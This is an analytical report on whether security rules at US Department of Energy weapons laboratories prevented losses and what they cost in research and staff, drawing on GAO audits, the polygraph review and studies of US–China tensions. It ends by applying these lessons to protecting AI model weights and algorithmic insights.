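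He has also asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 22 recruitment programmes to its list of risky Chinese partners, according to The Tribune's *US lawmaker urges Pentagon to expand China research security list*. Researchers on Chinese government scholarships would not be able to work on Pentagon-funded projects until their scholarships ended. These rules cover research funding, not entry to DOE laboratories, but DOE could apply the same test to applicants. It would exclude the professor with the second job but not a Chinese graduate of an American university who had no such ties. It would miss people who hid their affiliation or came under pressure later.

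### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The choice between a ban and case-by-case review depends largely on how many applicants would do harm, how many of those vetting would catch, and how much the other applicants would contribute. Suppose 1,000 Chinese scientists apply and ten would pass valuable know-how to China's military. If vetting catches five of the ten and wrongly refuses nobody, the laboratories admit 990 useful researchers and five harmful ones. A ban would then be worthwhile only if each harmful researcher did as much damage to the laboratories as having to replace about 200 useful ones. If 50 applicants would do harm and vetting caught only ten, the figure would fall to about 24.

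These numbers are invented because neither side has published real ones. DOE could find out how much its vetting misses by having analysts who read Chinese reinvestigate a random sample of the Chinese nationals it has approved. If the analysts found many hidden military ties, the senators would be right that the current checks fail. DOE would then have to work out whether it could afford to check everyone this thoroughly.

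DOE could also sort its known losses by how they happened. Better vetting could have prevented losses through people with ties that investigators could have found. The case for a ban would be stronger if losses repeatedly came through people who had no such ties when they arrived and who worked only on subjects DOE considered harmless. Losses through American citizens, computer break-ins or published papers wouldn't support either side, since a ban on foreign staff wouldn't stop them.

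The ban at the weapons laboratories offers a partial test of how much excluding scientists by nationality harms research. DOE could report how many waivers the laboratories have requested since April 2025, how many it has granted, and which projects lost people they couldn't replace. It could also find out where those people went, a question that studies of scientists leaving the United States address more broadly. The results might understate the harm from a wider ban, because the open-science laboratories do far more unclassified research with foreign partners.

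Some of this evidence would have to stay secret. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Energy Committee, objected to holding the 2025 hearing in public because it might reveal weaknesses to foreign spies. But DOE could publish totals for refusals, waivers and confirmed losses without naming anyone or describing its methods.

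## What security rules cost in people and research

Critics of strict security at the DOE laboratories say it harms research through delays, compliance hours, lost recruits, lost collaboration and low morale. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others. Auditors have reported how long recruits wait for clearances, and researchers have measured how American scientists with Chinese partners fared after federal investigations began. The most familiar claim, that security drives scientists out of the weapons laboratories, is harder to support because the best-documented wave of departures came around 2000, when technology companies were offering the same people far more money.

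### Waiting for a clearance

For *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), federal auditors at GAO collected staffing data from the three weapons laboratories, four production plants and the Nevada Test Site. The contractors running these sites told GAO that new staff were waiting one to two years for a clearance. Ten years later, Glauthier and colleagues put the wait at up to a year or longer. Both figures are too old to show how long a recruit waits in 2026.

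The wait for a clearance also delays training. GAO found that new employees generally needed two to three years of on-the-job training to fill a critical job at a weapons site, and that they couldn't get it without a clearance. A recruit who waited one or two years might take three to five years to become fully useful. In 2012 GAO again reported that some of these skills take at least three years to develop in a secure, classified workplace.

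If a laboratory hires 200 people a year into classified jobs and each waits 18 months for a clearance, about 300 employees will be waiting at a time. If they are half as useful as they would be with a clearance, the laboratory loses the work of 150 people. The figure of one half is a guess. Most of the sites in GAO's study gave waiting recruits unclassified projects, some of them at the forefront of their fields. The auditors put no value on this work, so there are rough figures for the wait but none for the research lost because of it.

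### Compliance hours and security budgets

A laboratory's security spending is hard to work out, partly because people disagree about what to include. Lobsenz, in *Despite Big Spending, Los Alamos Cyber Weaknesses Remain*, reported GAO's finding that Los Alamos had spent $433 million on its classified computer network since 2001, with only about a tenth going to the core cyber security programme. Security therefore cost the laboratory either $433 million or about $43 million, depending on whether the network itself counts. The larger figure includes a network that weapons designers would have needed in some form anyway.

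The 2015 commission's overhead figures have a similar problem because they combine the cost of guards with the costs of health and old nuclear buildings. Neither source gives security's share of a laboratory's budget.

The staff time that security rules take is even harder to measure than the money. One of the few exact figures is the 150 hours that Sandia's staff spent reviewing an NNSA proposal in 2015, but that proposal was about personnel rules. The best evidence on time lost partly to security comes from an emergency at Los Alamos.

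### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

On 16 July 2004, the director of Los Alamos suspended all work except activities he designated as critical. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partly blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened.

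GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that the laboratory and the NNSA sorted 384 activities by risk when restarting work. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, resumed by the middle of August. The 25 moderately hazardous ones followed between late August and November. Most of the 18 riskiest, which included work with nuclear materials or classified disks, resumed between October and February.

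Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million. GAO calculated that it would have been about $155 million if the laboratory had counted all of its administrative support. The NNSA estimated $370 million, which it described as an upper limit.

The estimates differ so widely because Los Alamos and the NNSA counted partly reopened units differently. GAO gave the example of a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day, whose staff spent 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work. Once the low- and moderate-risk work had resumed, Los Alamos would count a loss of $1,000 a day, while the NNSA would count the full $10,000 until everything had reopened.

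GAO thought the laboratory's figure was too low and NNSA officials admitted that theirs was too high, so the true cost probably lies between them. Nobody can be more precise, because Los Alamos hadn't set up accounting codes for time spent on the shutdown. In December 2004 the NNSA asked employees to correct their time records from October onwards. The laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million, and the NNSA dropped the idea.

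The shutdown probably hurt research less than its financial cost suggests. Some scientists who couldn't do their experiments wrote papers or caught up on work they had put off. The weapons programme changed only one major delivery date, and its managers told GAO that almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of fiscal year 2005. But they were judging their own programmes, and staff working on the W76 and W88 warheads had less time left to analyse test results and correct designs.

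Even the lower estimate covers more than the cost of security rules. Safety problems helped cause the shutdown and took up much of the restart, and GAO didn't separate safety costs from security costs. People who favour strict rules could also argue that the money was a cost of breaking the rules rather than of having them. The episode does show that a security lapse can stop a lot of low-risk work, which made up 89 per cent of the activities that Los Alamos sorted.

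### Who left the weapons laboratories around 2000

In September 2000, Senator Domenici told the Senate that the weapons laboratories were attracting fewer of the best new scientists than ever before. He said the laboratories had measured this by comparing how many people they invited with how many accepted, and that unusually large numbers of staff were planning to leave. He blamed security investigations, limits on travel and cuts in research funds (*Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001*, Congressional Record, 2000). Domenici represented New Mexico and was defending a bill with $600 million more for defence work than the House wanted, so he had reasons to emphasise the laboratories' problems.

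Hafner (2000) reported in *Commercial News* that staff had traditionally left the weapons laboratories at a rate of about 4 per cent a year, but that the rate had risen above 10 per cent in fields such as advanced computing and biotechnology.

| Group | Share of staff leaving in a year |
|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories, traditional rate | about 4% |
| Some Sandia computing groups | 11% |
| Parts of Lawrence Livermore | 12% |
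| Advanced Computing Laboratory, Los Alamos | 41% (14 of 34 people, including some preparing to leave) |
| Private industry | close to 25% |

The 41 per cent describes one small group, and four people from Los Alamos had followed a colleague to the same software company. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said that December that the laboratory's overall attrition rate had not changed much in five years. In Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000), he admitted losing people in key areas such as computer science, but said that private-sector jobs and cuts in research and travel money had done just as much as security to make people leave. Browne had an interest in reassuring people that his laboratory was stable. But Fleck's *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (2000) reports that in August he had been among the officials who told Congress that the laboratories were losing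 staff. Both statements can be true if the losses were concentrated in a few fields.

### Separating security from pay

Companies were offering senior scientists who earned $90,000 about 50 per cent more, plus stock options, according to Hafner. Housing around Livermore had become very expensive as Silicon Valley spread towards the area. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore, had offered staff better terms for retiring early, mainly to make room for younger professors. *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000) reports that Livermore attributed scientists' resignations from its National Ignition Facility that year to the budget rather than fear of security measures.

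Federal oversight made it harder to compete on pay. Dave Rakestraw, a scientist who left Sandia to start a company, told Hafner that he once spent two months trying to hire an outside manager, but the laboratory did not offer the $135,000 the man wanted. A laboratory with no secrets could lose recruits in the same way.

Three comparisons help separate these causes, the first of which is between fields. If security had been the main reason people left, weapons designers should have left fastest, because they were under the most suspicion. Gusterson, an academic, said in Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) that he had heard many of them were thinking of leaving, but the high departure rates Hafner reported were mostly in computing and biotechnology, where companies were hiring.

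The second comparison is with NASA's Ames Research Center, a civilian laboratory in Silicon Valley. It was also losing senior engineers to start-ups, although it didn't design nuclear weapons and hadn't been through the Lee affair. This suggests that the weapons laboratories would have had trouble keeping people in 2000 even without a security crackdown.

The third comparison is between 2000 and 2004. By 2004 all three weapons laboratories had been recruiting and keeping good scientists for several years, and had rehired some who had left during the dot-com boom, according to *Nuke Lab Brain Drain Stopped* (2004). Many of the rules from 1999 and 2000 were still in force. The job market had changed, although the FBI's investigations had also faded from the news. If the rules themselves had been driving people away, the laboratories should have kept losing them.

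Low pay and security rules may also reinforce each other as reasons to leave. Pete Beckman, a computer scientist who left Los Alamos in April 2000, told Hafner that he hadn't minded earning 30 per cent less than a company would pay while he thought he had the best job in the world, and that he left when he no longer felt that way. Someone like Beckman will give money as the reason on an exit form, even though he had turned down higher pay for nearly four years. Security rules may therefore have driven away an uncounted number of people who would otherwise have stayed for less pay.

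### Recruitment since 2000

GAO's 2005 study found that the eight weapons sites had hired 69 per cent more critically skilled staff than they lost between fiscal years 2000 and 2003. Almost all of the 20 managers the auditors interviewed believed their sites had the people they needed. These results are evidence against the gloomier predictions of 2000, although they cover production plants as well as laboratories, and the number of new staff is a poor measure of how good they were. The sites also had to prepare for a wave of retirements, since about 37 per cent of the critically skilled workforce was over 51.

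GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from later data. The auditors studied six contractors with about 55,000 employees at seven sites and found that they had generally met their staffing plans from fiscal year 2018 to 2022. Attrition was close to the rate in the federal government and well below the rate in industry. It jumped in 2021 and 2022, as resignations did across the country. The contractors complained mainly about pay and benefits. Some also complained about how long the NNSA took to approve changes to them, a delay caused by general oversight rather than secrecy rules. Besides the NNSA's own human resources branch, as many as nine other officials or offices might have to review a request.

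Old buildings may also put recruits off. According to GAO, many of the NNSA's science and engineering facilities are decades old, and a major 2022 review urged the agency to plan to renew both its facilities and its workforce.

The laboratories have also continued to produce good science. The National Academies judged the weapons laboratories' research healthy in 2013. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility, which scientists had been leaving in 2000, achieved a fusion reaction that released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the target. First-rate research is therefore possible under strict security, though we can't tell from these successes what else the laboratories might have done with the recruits who went elsewhere.

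The citizenship requirement for clearances has a more direct effect on recruitment. Contractors told GAO in 2005 that fewer citizens were seeking advanced technical degrees, and the head of the NNSA told Congress much the same in 2023. When Los Alamos advertised a postdoctoral job in nuclear materials, it received 24 applications, none from a US citizen, according to *Report on Foreign National Involvement* (2001). This is a single case, from an applied research programme, but it shows how small the pool of citizen applicants can be in a narrow field.

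A broader count from Los Alamos may understate the effect of security rules on hiring. The laboratory stopped hiring foreign nationals in November 1999, and Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000) reported little effect on postdoctoral hiring because only three of the 56 applicants in December were foreign. But these applicants applied after the freeze began, and foreign scientists who had heard about it may not have bothered to apply.

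The laboratories have good figures on how many people they hire and lose, and these don't support the claim that security has emptied the weapons laboratories of staff. But the figures leave out anyone who never applied, and they don't compare the quality of the people who came with that of the people who might have come.

### What happened to scientists with Chinese partners

The strongest evidence on lost collaboration comes from universities and medical research. In August 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021, disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, tested whether American scientists with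 Chinese partners then became less productive.

They compared two groups of senior life scientists in the United States. The first was 35,140 people who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 people who had worked with partners in other foreign countries but not in China. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021 to see whether the gap between them changed after the investigations began. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally.

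Before the investigations, the scientists with Chinese partners averaged 384 citations a year for that year's papers, and afterwards they averaged 147. A comparison group is needed because most of that fall is due to recent papers having had less time to attract citations. The comparison group's average also fell, from 114 to 48. The scientists with Chinese partners kept 38 per cent of their earlier figure, while the comparison group kept 42 per cent. They therefore had about 9 per cent fewer citations than if they had kept pace with the comparison group.

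After adjusting for past productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues found that the scientists with Chinese partners published about 2 per cent fewer papers in biomedical journals than expected, and that citations to their papers fell by about 10 per cent. The loss affected many more scientists than the 214 in the disclosed cases, and was no worse at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere. The scientists did not make up for it by working more with other countries.

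The study's main weakness is that the pandemic disrupted work with China more than work with many other countries. The gap had begun to narrow in 2019, before Covid, and the fields that relied most on NIH money lost the most, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain everything. Citations may have fallen because the papers were worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite them. The study also can't fully separate the effects of the NIH's letters from those of the Justice Department's prosecutions and the general hostility between the US and Chinese governments.

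Interviews with 12 scientists suggested how the damage happened. Some had lost access to students, laboratories or machines in China. Others had changed research topics because any mistake in reporting a Chinese partnership might bring scrutiny. The scientists also described frequent meetings with university administrators about rules that kept changing. This is some of the better testimony on the time spent on compliance, although nobody measured how long the meetings took.

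This result probably applies best to the open-science laboratories, which publish their research, employ many foreign scientists and depend on partners abroad. Even there, it may exaggerate the effect of DOE's rules. DOE decides whether to admit a foreign researcher before the work starts, while the NIH was examining what scientists had failed to disclose in the past, which people may find more frightening. The result has little bearing on classified weapons work, which couldn't have had Chinese partners to lose. It is relevant to weapons scientists mainly through the unclassified research they do or draw on.

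### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

Patent secrecy orders are a closer parallel to classification. During the war, the patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, then lifted the orders all at once when the war ended. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study how secrecy affects later invention.

Gross found that firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas of technology, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors also made less use of the secret work. According to Gross's summary, patents kept secret for a long time received fewer citations from later patents.

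The result about firms applies poorly to a weapons laboratory. A company wants a patent so that it can sell something, and a secrecy order prevents the sale. A weapons scientist works for a salary on a problem the government chose, and knows from the start that the results will be secret. Firms outside the wartime research effort reacted most strongly, which suggests that secrecy is less of a deterrent to organisations already working for the government, as the laboratories do.

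The result about later inventors is more relevant, because nobody can build on work they haven't seen, whoever did it. The loss should be smaller inside the weapons programme, where cleared colleagues can read classified reports, though need-to-know limits keep many of them from seeing a given report. Patent data also leave out research that never leads to a patent. The study is good evidence that secrecy slows the spread of ideas, but it can't show how much research the weapons laboratories lose this way.

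### Morale and the fear of investigation

In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) reported poor morale at Los Alamos. Browne also told Congress that staff thought the government was questioning their loyalty, and Domenici said that investigators had kept some of the country's most experienced weapons scientists under suspicion for 14 weeks. A petition against polygraph tests drew 466 electronic signatures, though people who sign petitions aren't a random sample of employees. These accounts agree, and there is little reason to doubt that morale was low, but none of them shows how much less work people did.

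In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It led to criminal charges against about two dozen academic scientists before the department dropped the name in 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of these said they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form.

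Xie and colleagues warned that the survey probably exaggerates the harm. They had no list of Chinese-American scientists to sample at random, and worried people may have been keener to answer. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded after prosecutors charged an MIT professor, Gang Chen, in a case they later dropped. Respondents also had reasons other than investigators to be afraid. Eighty-three per cent had been insulted outside work in the past year, and 65 per cent of the whole sample named anti-Asian violence as a reason for feeling unsafe.

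The same researchers also studied actual moves, using 2.3 million papers to trace scientists of Chinese origin who left American institutions for Chinese ones. By 2018, three to four times as many experienced scientists were returning each year as in 2005–2010, and the number rose faster afterwards in most fields. Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, reported that departures rose by 75 per cent after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because Chinese universities were offering more money and prestige. Even so, very few scientists returned compared with the number who stayed.

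The survey's findings probably apply in part to Chinese-American scientists at DOE laboratories, since they read the same news and may have colleagues at universities who were investigated. But people who accept a job with a clearance have already agreed to let the government examine their private lives, so they may be harder to frighten than professors. They may also resent suspicion more, because they have passed the checks.

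Exit surveys could show whether security was among the reasons people left the weapons laboratories. In 2024 GAO found that the NNSA wasn't collecting these surveys from its contractors. GAO recommended that the agency work out what information it needed on recruitment and retention, and the NNSA agreed.

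## Whether stricter rules prevented losses

Preventing enough leaks could justify strict security even if critics are right about all its drawbacks, but there is little direct evidence of how many leaks the rules prevented. Less than a year after the Rudman report, two hard drives of weapons data went missing at Los Alamos. A major scientific review of polygraph screening concluded that it would either miss most spies or wrongly implicate large numbers of loyal employees. The case for technical controls on classified files is stronger, though it rests more on how the controls work than on any record of thefts they prevented.

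### Why prevention is hard to measure

A spy who copies a file leaves the original where it was, so a laboratory may never learn of the theft. The US government learned of the W-88 leak only because it obtained a Chinese document. Deterrence is just as hard to see. If a physicist decides not to copy a file because the computer would log it, nobody records the decision. A year without known thefts could therefore mean that the rules worked, that nobody tried to steal anything, or that a theft went undetected.

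Counting security violations doesn't show whether stricter rules prevented losses, because better detection raises the count. Suppose staff mislay classified items 40 times a year and the laboratory notices 10 of these lapses. If bar codes and regular inventories then halve the lapses to 20 but help the laboratory notice 15 of them, the recorded number rises by half.

The count also depends on how managers treat people who report their mistakes. In August 2000, a Los Alamos employee told Baker and Hamilton that a few years earlier, DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged staff to report more violations. Reports shot up, the employee said, and then officials "started coming after us". Any later fall in reports could mean that security had improved or that staff had learned not to report violations.

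### The missing hard drives

The two drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which would be sent to disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Each drive was about the size of a pack of cards and fitted into a laptop that the team took on missions. The data on them could have helped an enemy design a nuclear weapon.

Staff noticed on 7 May 2000 that the drives were missing from their vault, but senior managers at Los Alamos didn't hear about it until 1 June. On 16 June both drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but still inside the secure area of the weapons design division. They had been missing for at least 40 days, possibly since January.

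Baker and Hamilton could not say whether someone had stolen the drives or mislaid them. They didn't interview the people who might have been involved, because they didn't want to interfere with the criminal investigation. Richardson told senators on 21 June that there was no evidence of espionage, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report*. This was only limited reassurance, because the data wasn't encrypted and a spy could have copied it and put the drives back.

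Rudman thought the incident showed that DOE had ignored his panel. He told Nextgov that there had been too much infighting and "too little attention paid to the report". He dismissed the hiring of four-star generals as a fig leaf and said DOE needed the basic security of a remote army post. The article's stronger claim, that nothing had happened after the panel called for better computer security, was an exaggeration. DOE had set up a team of computer security experts in 1999, as the same article mentions, and had also begun polygraph screening and tightened its rules on foreign visitors.

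Rudman had a stronger case about the drives themselves. His panel had urged the weapons laboratories to resume tracking their most sensitive documents. A year later, Baker and Hamilton still had to recommend bar codes, encryption and sign-out procedures for vaults. The emergency team shared its vault with another programme. The team's drives held a large collection of weapons data but were classified Secret, the same as the individual documents in it. Baker and Hamilton thought such a collection needed stronger protection than any single document. Many of the measures DOE and Congress had added since the Lee case were aimed at employees and visitors, and would not have shown that a drive had left its vault.

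Baker and Hamilton found no evidence that a missing or faulty rule had caused the loss. They considered DOE's rules for classified information rigorous, but worried that there were too many to follow easily. The rules already prohibited taking the drives out of the vault without accounting for them, and gave staff eight hours to report them missing. Some employees argued that the drives didn't count as missing until 30 May, when staff established that another laboratory didn't have them, but managers rejected this argument. Baker and Hamilton thought that anyone who considered a three-week delay acceptable must not understand or respect the rules, which supports the Rudman panel's complaint about laboratory culture.

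But they also blamed confusion over who was in charge. Some DOE officials thought Los Alamos was responsible for the team's security, while managers at Los Alamos thought DOE was. The University of California's contract made the university responsible, but a former chairman of its own advisory committee on the laboratories didn't know this. Baker and Hamilton agreed with Rudman that appointing a general as DOE's security chief wasn't the solution. He had no direct authority over the laboratory's staff, so people could easily blame him for problems he couldn't fix.

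The other main problem was that, after the Lee prosecution, employees feared a mistake could send them to prison. One told Baker and Hamilton that a year earlier he or she would have tried to work with security staff, but was now too scared to talk to anyone. Baker and Hamilton concluded that treating lapses as crimes would lead people to hide them, and they wanted DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy.

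If they were right, strict enforcement may have made this lapse more dangerous by delaying the search. The three-week silence is consistent with that, but Baker and Hamilton hadn't spoken to the people who kept silent. Those people may have believed another laboratory had the drives. The employees who did speak also had reason to criticise the investigation, since some of their colleagues had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers.

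The incident shows that the reforms of 1999 didn't prevent a serious lapse. It can't show how many other lapses they did prevent.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer questions. An examiner judges from these reactions whether the person is lying. Police usually ask about a particular event, such as whether a suspect took a certain file home. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer.

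The most thorough review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote at DOE's request. The committee estimated the accuracy of polygraphs from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. In these studies polygraphs did much better than chance but were far from perfect, and the committee thought they were almost certainly less accurate in screening.

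To show what this meant for DOE, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee believed that real polygraph screening would be less accurate.

The examiner must also decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The committee calculated outcomes for a "suspicious" threshold, which catches most spies, and a "friendly" one, which fails few loyal employees.

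| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |

In a group of 10 spies and 9,990 loyal employees, 80 per cent of the spies and 16 per cent of the loyal employees fail the test at the suspicious threshold. That is eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. DOE would have to investigate all 1,606 to find the eight, and the other two spies would have passed.

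At the friendly threshold, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The test gives the right answer for more than 99.5 per cent of employees, but DOE would be right about 99.9 per cent of them if it tested nobody and assumed that everyone was loyal.

The test does so badly because spies are rare. The committee also imagined using it on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the suspicious threshold, about 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent people would fail, so 83 per cent of those who failed would be guilty. The test can therefore be useful in a criminal investigation even though it is nearly useless for screening laboratory staff.

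Nobody knows how many spies work at DOE, and the committee chose ten only as an illustration. Even if there were 100 spies among the 10,000 employees, the suspicious threshold would catch 80 of them, but about 20 loyal employees would fail for every spy caught.

Supporters of polygraphs say the committee underestimated the tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American Polygraph Association cites studies, most of them about specific events, that put polygraph accuracy at 80 to 98 per cent. Even if a test were right 98 per cent of the time about both spies and loyal employees, about 200 loyal employees would fail it, along with nearly all of the ten spies.

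A better argument for screening is that it deters spies and gets people to confess. National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted during a polygraph examination than about the test result. The Redmond panel, which reviewed counterintelligence at the weapons laboratories for a House committee in 2000, accepted that polygraphs weren't definitive but called them essential to a broader programme.

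The National Research Council agreed that polygraph screening probably has some value as a deterrent. But that value depends on people believing the test works, and a foreign intelligence service may train its spies to beat it. The council also warned that agencies may neglect other precautions if they trust the polygraph too much. Few DOE employees failed their tests, and the council took this as a sign that the department was using a fairly lenient threshold, which most spies would have passed.

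### What DOE changed

DOE at first proposed keeping its polygraph programme, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most of the comments it received were critical, and some managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. DOE's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended routine polygraph screening of applicants and employees when there was no specific cause.

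People in the most sensitive jobs now have a counterintelligence evaluation before they start and at least every five years afterwards. Officials review the person's security file and other information that DOE holds. If they find an unresolved foreign connection, they may also look at the person's finances and travel. The Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in August 2026, allows DOE to require a polygraph in these situations:

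- the evaluation suggests that the person may have secret foreign ties
- another agency requires a test for joint work or a temporary posting
- DOE selects the employee at random
- DOE is investigating a specific incident with a possible foreign connection

Under the 2006 policy, DOE can't punish someone or deny them access to classified information solely because of a polygraph result. But an employee who refuses a test about a specific incident will normally lose that access.

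An imperfect test is more useful when there is already a reason to test someone. Suppose that evaluations narrowed the committee's 10,000 employees down to 50, five of whom were spies (the 50 and the five are invented figures). At the suspicious threshold, the test would catch four of the five and fail about seven loyal employees, instead of nearly 1,600. Five other spies would go untested, but investigators could look closely at the 11 people who failed far more easily than at 1,606.

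The random tests have the original problem, because nearly everyone selected will be loyal. DOE defended them as a deterrent, citing the committee's view that unpredictable tests probably deter people more than scheduled ones. That is plausible, but again nobody can count the spies the tests deterred.

### Scientists who took their skills to China

Some losses don't involve theft. In *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), Strider Technologies, a private company that sells security data, identified 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdocs, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. At least one of the permanent staff had held a Q clearance. The total matches the House Select Committee on China's figure of more than 160.

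Strider wrote that it was not suggesting that anyone it named had broken the law. The Chinese government had paid for the training of at least ten of the visitors and postdocs on condition that they return. To attract scientists back, China also gave those who joined its Thousand Talents programme about $155,000 each, as well as research money.

One of Strider's cases shows how hard it can be to tell skill from stolen information. A Chinese postdoc worked at Los Alamos from 2000 to 2003 under a scientist who studied very hard materials. In 2004 the scientist wrote in a laboratory journal that such materials were promising for warheads that penetrate deep into the ground. The former postdoc had returned to China by 2007, when he filed a defence patent there on similar technology. Strider believes he probably used or copied Los Alamos research.

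He could have done this using what he had learned in the laboratory and from published literature, without taking any secret files. A similar patent doesn't show whether he took any. But he arrived after DOE had tightened its rules on foreign visitors in 1999, so if there was a transfer, those rules didn't prevent it.

The 162 scientists are good evidence that people trained at a weapons laboratory have gone on to help China, in some cases with military research, but it is hard to judge from them how much the United States lost. The total averages fewer than five people a year, and Strider Technologies didn't say how many Chinese scientists stayed in the United States after leaving Los Alamos. Its figures for military work are also incomplete. Excluding those at one university in Shenzhen, Strider found at least 13 scientists who had worked for defence organisations or on research sponsored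 by such organisations, and at least seven with ties to China's nuclear weapons complex, though some people may be in both groups.

A scientist's return may also benefit China less than it appears. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that China can benefit from scientists who stay abroad, because they may be more productive there and can still help from a distance. If so, the number of returns is a poor measure of what China gains.

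In 2019 DOE began barring its scientists from foreign talent programmes. This rule suited the problem better than a polygraph because it dealt with the payments and obligations that drew people away. But Strider's data can't show whether it worked. Recruitment from Los Alamos into Thousand Talents had already peaked between 2013 and 2016, and information about the programme began to disappear from Chinese public sources in October 2018. A lower count after 2019 could therefore mean that fewer people joined or that China had become better at hiding them.

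### Which rules have evidence behind them

The best evidence that a rule works comes from tests that inspectors can run themselves, such as trying to read an encrypted drive or to take a disk out of a vault without signing for it. If the attempt succeeds, the laboratory knows that the control has failed and can fix it. Laboratories cannot test a polygraph programme in this way, because nobody knows which employees are spies.

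Controls on removable media, such as disks and portable drives, would also have helped in the one serious loss that Baker and Hamilton studied. Encryption would have protected the data from anyone who had the drives but not the key. Regular inventories and a sign-out log could have revealed much earlier that the drives were gone and who had them last. Baker and Hamilton also suggested sending the emergency team its data over a secure link instead of having it carry drives, which could improve security and reduce paperwork. Richardson ordered encryption and better vault controls in June 2000, but Baker and Hamilton's review came too soon afterwards to show whether these measures worked.

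Some evidence supports background checks. After DOE let two laboratories skip some checks in 1994, the FBI and GAO found that suspected foreign agents had entered laboratories without officials knowing their backgrounds. Checks can evidently identify people the government already suspects, but they are less useful against someone with a clean record. The cases from the 1990s also don't show how many of the suspected agents took anything.

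DOE could easily show compliance with routine polygraph screening by counting how many people had taken the test, but it could not as easily show that the screening protected secrets. Some computer rules had the same problem. Los Alamos employees complained that they couldn't leave programs running during bathroom breaks, which prevented them from running longer programs they needed. A laboratory could report full compliance with such a rule without knowing whether it had protected any secrets.

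Even the best controls on drives and files cannot protect information that people remember. Baker and Hamilton noted that weapons designers left the building every day with the most sensitive information in their heads, which guards and gates could not prevent.

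## How security rules would slow AI model development

Like a weapons laboratory, a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, has secrets in its files and in its employees' memories. The files contain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The employees remember algorithmic insights, or knowledge of how to train a model well. Security rules would slow an AI company through the same five channels as a DOE laboratory, from waiting time to lower morale. But AI development moves faster than weapons design and draws more on outside work, so the same rule can slow an AI company more.

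### How AI development differs from weapons design

Stolen model weights are ready to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, at a price RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A stolen warhead design is less immediately useful, because the thief still has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium and build the weapon.

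Algorithmic insights are more like warhead designs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a rival that has all three can use the method in every model it trains afterwards.

Weights are easier to guard than insights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes and can stay on secure servers, because most employees can use a model without being able to read the whole file. An insight may fit into a few sentences. Experts at a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that one as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call.

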